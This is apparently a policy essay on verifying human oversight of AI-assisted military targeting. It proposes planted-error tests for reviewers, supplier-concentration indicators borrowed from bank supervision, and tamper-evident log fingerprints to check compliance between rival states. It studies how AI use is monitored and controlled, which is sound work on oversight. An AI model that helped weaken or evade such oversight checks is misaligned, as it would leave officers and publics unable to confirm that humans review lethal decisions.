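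*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's main route for buying software has no fixed point at which anyone must show that human oversight works before a targeting program goes ahead. Kane and Chaudhry add that a Pentagon board can now waive testing rules that are not in statute. They think removing old barriers was overdue, but that the department hasn't built enough evaluation capacity to match. If they are right about the board's powers, Congress could prevent the board from waiving a test for planted errors by putting the test into law.

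Lawfare reports that the defence act for fiscal 2026 created a team to assess military AI models and requires each intelligence agency to track how effective, safe and lawful its AI is. Members of Congress can also read classified results, but they can't interpret a catch rate of 50 percent without knowing how hard the cases were, so they need GAO's auditors or their own testers to explain it.

Allies could independently test each other's dependence on AI. A British or NATO headquarters that runs Palantir's software could plant errors for an American headquarters to catch, and the Americans could do the same for them. Neither staff would know which errors the other had planted. Allies that share software also share its blind spots, and one that has spent heavily on the product may not want to find problems with it. Still, a government about to join a campaign has good reason to ask when its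 partner last worked without AI.

### What financial regulators already do

Banks increasingly use AI from the same few companies, and regulators want to know what would happen if one of those companies failed. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published a report on monitoring this in October 2025. Its case study suggests indicators of three things that translate easily into military terms:

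- Criticality is how much would stop without the supplier. A headquarters can measure it by switching the system off.
- Concentration is how much of the work goes through one supplier.
- Substitutability is how quickly, and at what cost, the user could change to another.

The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, adds the squares of the suppliers' shares. One supplier with all the work scores 1. Three with 70, 20 and 10 percent score 0.54 (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), and four with equal shares score 0.25. The Financial Stability Board stresses that the supply chain has layers. A command that used four language models equally on one platform would score 0.25 for models and 1 for platforms, so a single figure would obscure the greater concentration in platforms.

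A contract can make substitution easier. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that the state should control, among other things, when to replace a model, when to return to an earlier version and who keeps the logs. An auditor could check who controls each of these before a dispute begins.

Financial regulators gather evidence on AI adoption through surveys, supervisory reports, vendor data and talks with industry, according to FSB slides. A defence ministry could do the same, starting with a yearly questionnaire to every command. However, *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that many authorities are still at an early stage, lack agreed definitions and find it difficult to judge how critical a service is. Their questions are sensible, but this kind of monitoring has not yet predicted a failure.

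A military version of bank supervision would lack several advantages. Bank regulators are independent and can fine the banks they supervise, whereas the Pentagon's testers and inspectors belong to the department they examine. A regulator can also compare hundreds of banks, but there is only one Central Command. Banks discover many of their mistakes quickly because they lose money. The financial indicators mainly track suppliers and markets, so they would be more useful to Pentagon official Emil Michael than to critics who worry that officers approve strikes without looking. Detecting that would require planting errors to see whether officers catch them and keeping logs of their reviews.

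### Secrecy, workload and the enemy

Much of the evidence is rightly secret, but the Pentagon already has ways to report on secret work. When the test office's annual report is classified, the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version at the same time, according to an August letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The letter criticizes the test office for taking its reports offline, so the inspector general's Maven evaluation is a better precedent. Its findings are classified, but its title, its date and the decision to follow it up are public. A command could likewise classify the results of its removal tests but publish their titles, their dates and any decision to follow them up.

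The checks on silent errors, at least, add only a modest workload. For example, a headquarters with 400 targets a day and ten reviewers on twelve-hour shifts has 120 hours of reviewer time a day. Four planted errors at three minutes each take 12 minutes, the 20 blind cases take two hours, and auditing seven approvals at an hour each takes seven hours. The total is 9.2 hours, or about 8 percent of the reviewers' capacity, and most of that work could go to a separate audit team. During the worst days of a war, a commander might reasonably suspend the audits but keep the planted errors, since they take so little time.

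Kane and Chaudhry also dispute that testing slows adoption. They argue that users learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has identified how it fails. That seems right for failures people notice. If users don't notice the failures, the model may become popular anyway, which is a stronger reason to test it.

Few people should have access to test results that would help a spy, such as a file showing which camouflage fools the reviewers. But an enemy can also learn by moving decoys around and watching which ones get bombed. A command that refused to run tests for fear of leaks could know less about its own weaknesses than its enemy does. Strong results might be worth publishing, since an enemy gains less from attacking a data centre if the staff can handle urgent targets without it.

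### Could rival states check each other?

Under the Shenzhen understanding between the United States and China, humans should take part in military decisions made with AI, but it would be hard for either country to verify that the other complies. Arms inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, which don't show how carefully an officer considers a decision. Logs would be the closest evidence of that, but they list a country's most secret targets. A government could also write false logs, or show inspectors one version of its software and use another.

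Public sources such as procurement notices, training manuals and articles by officers may describe a rival military's staffing and the pace of its decisions. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which studies how open sources could reveal a loss of control over AI, argues that detection has to consider the quality of oversight and flag conditions that undermine it, such as excessive speed or a culture that rewards speed. An analyst who learned that a rival had closed its manual targeting school would have a useful clue that it had come to depend on AI, but still couldn't tell how many errors the rival's reviewers catch.

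Invited observers could see more. European states have exchanged observers at large military exercises for decades, and two rivals could agree to watch each other's staff handle fictional targets with the AI switched off. This would show that a selected team could do the work without AI on a planned day, but not that ordinary units could, or that they would do so in a war.

States could also make their logs harder to rewrite. A computer can reduce a day's log to a short digital fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the contents but changes completely if anyone alters a word. Every evening, a headquarters could give that fingerprint to a rival or a neutral country. If a strike killed the rival's citizens by mistake, the headquarters could later release that day's log and prove that nobody had edited it since. The method can't show that the log was honest when someone wrote it. But it would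 make a cover-up harder, because officers would have to falsify the record on the day of the strike, probably before they knew about the mistake.
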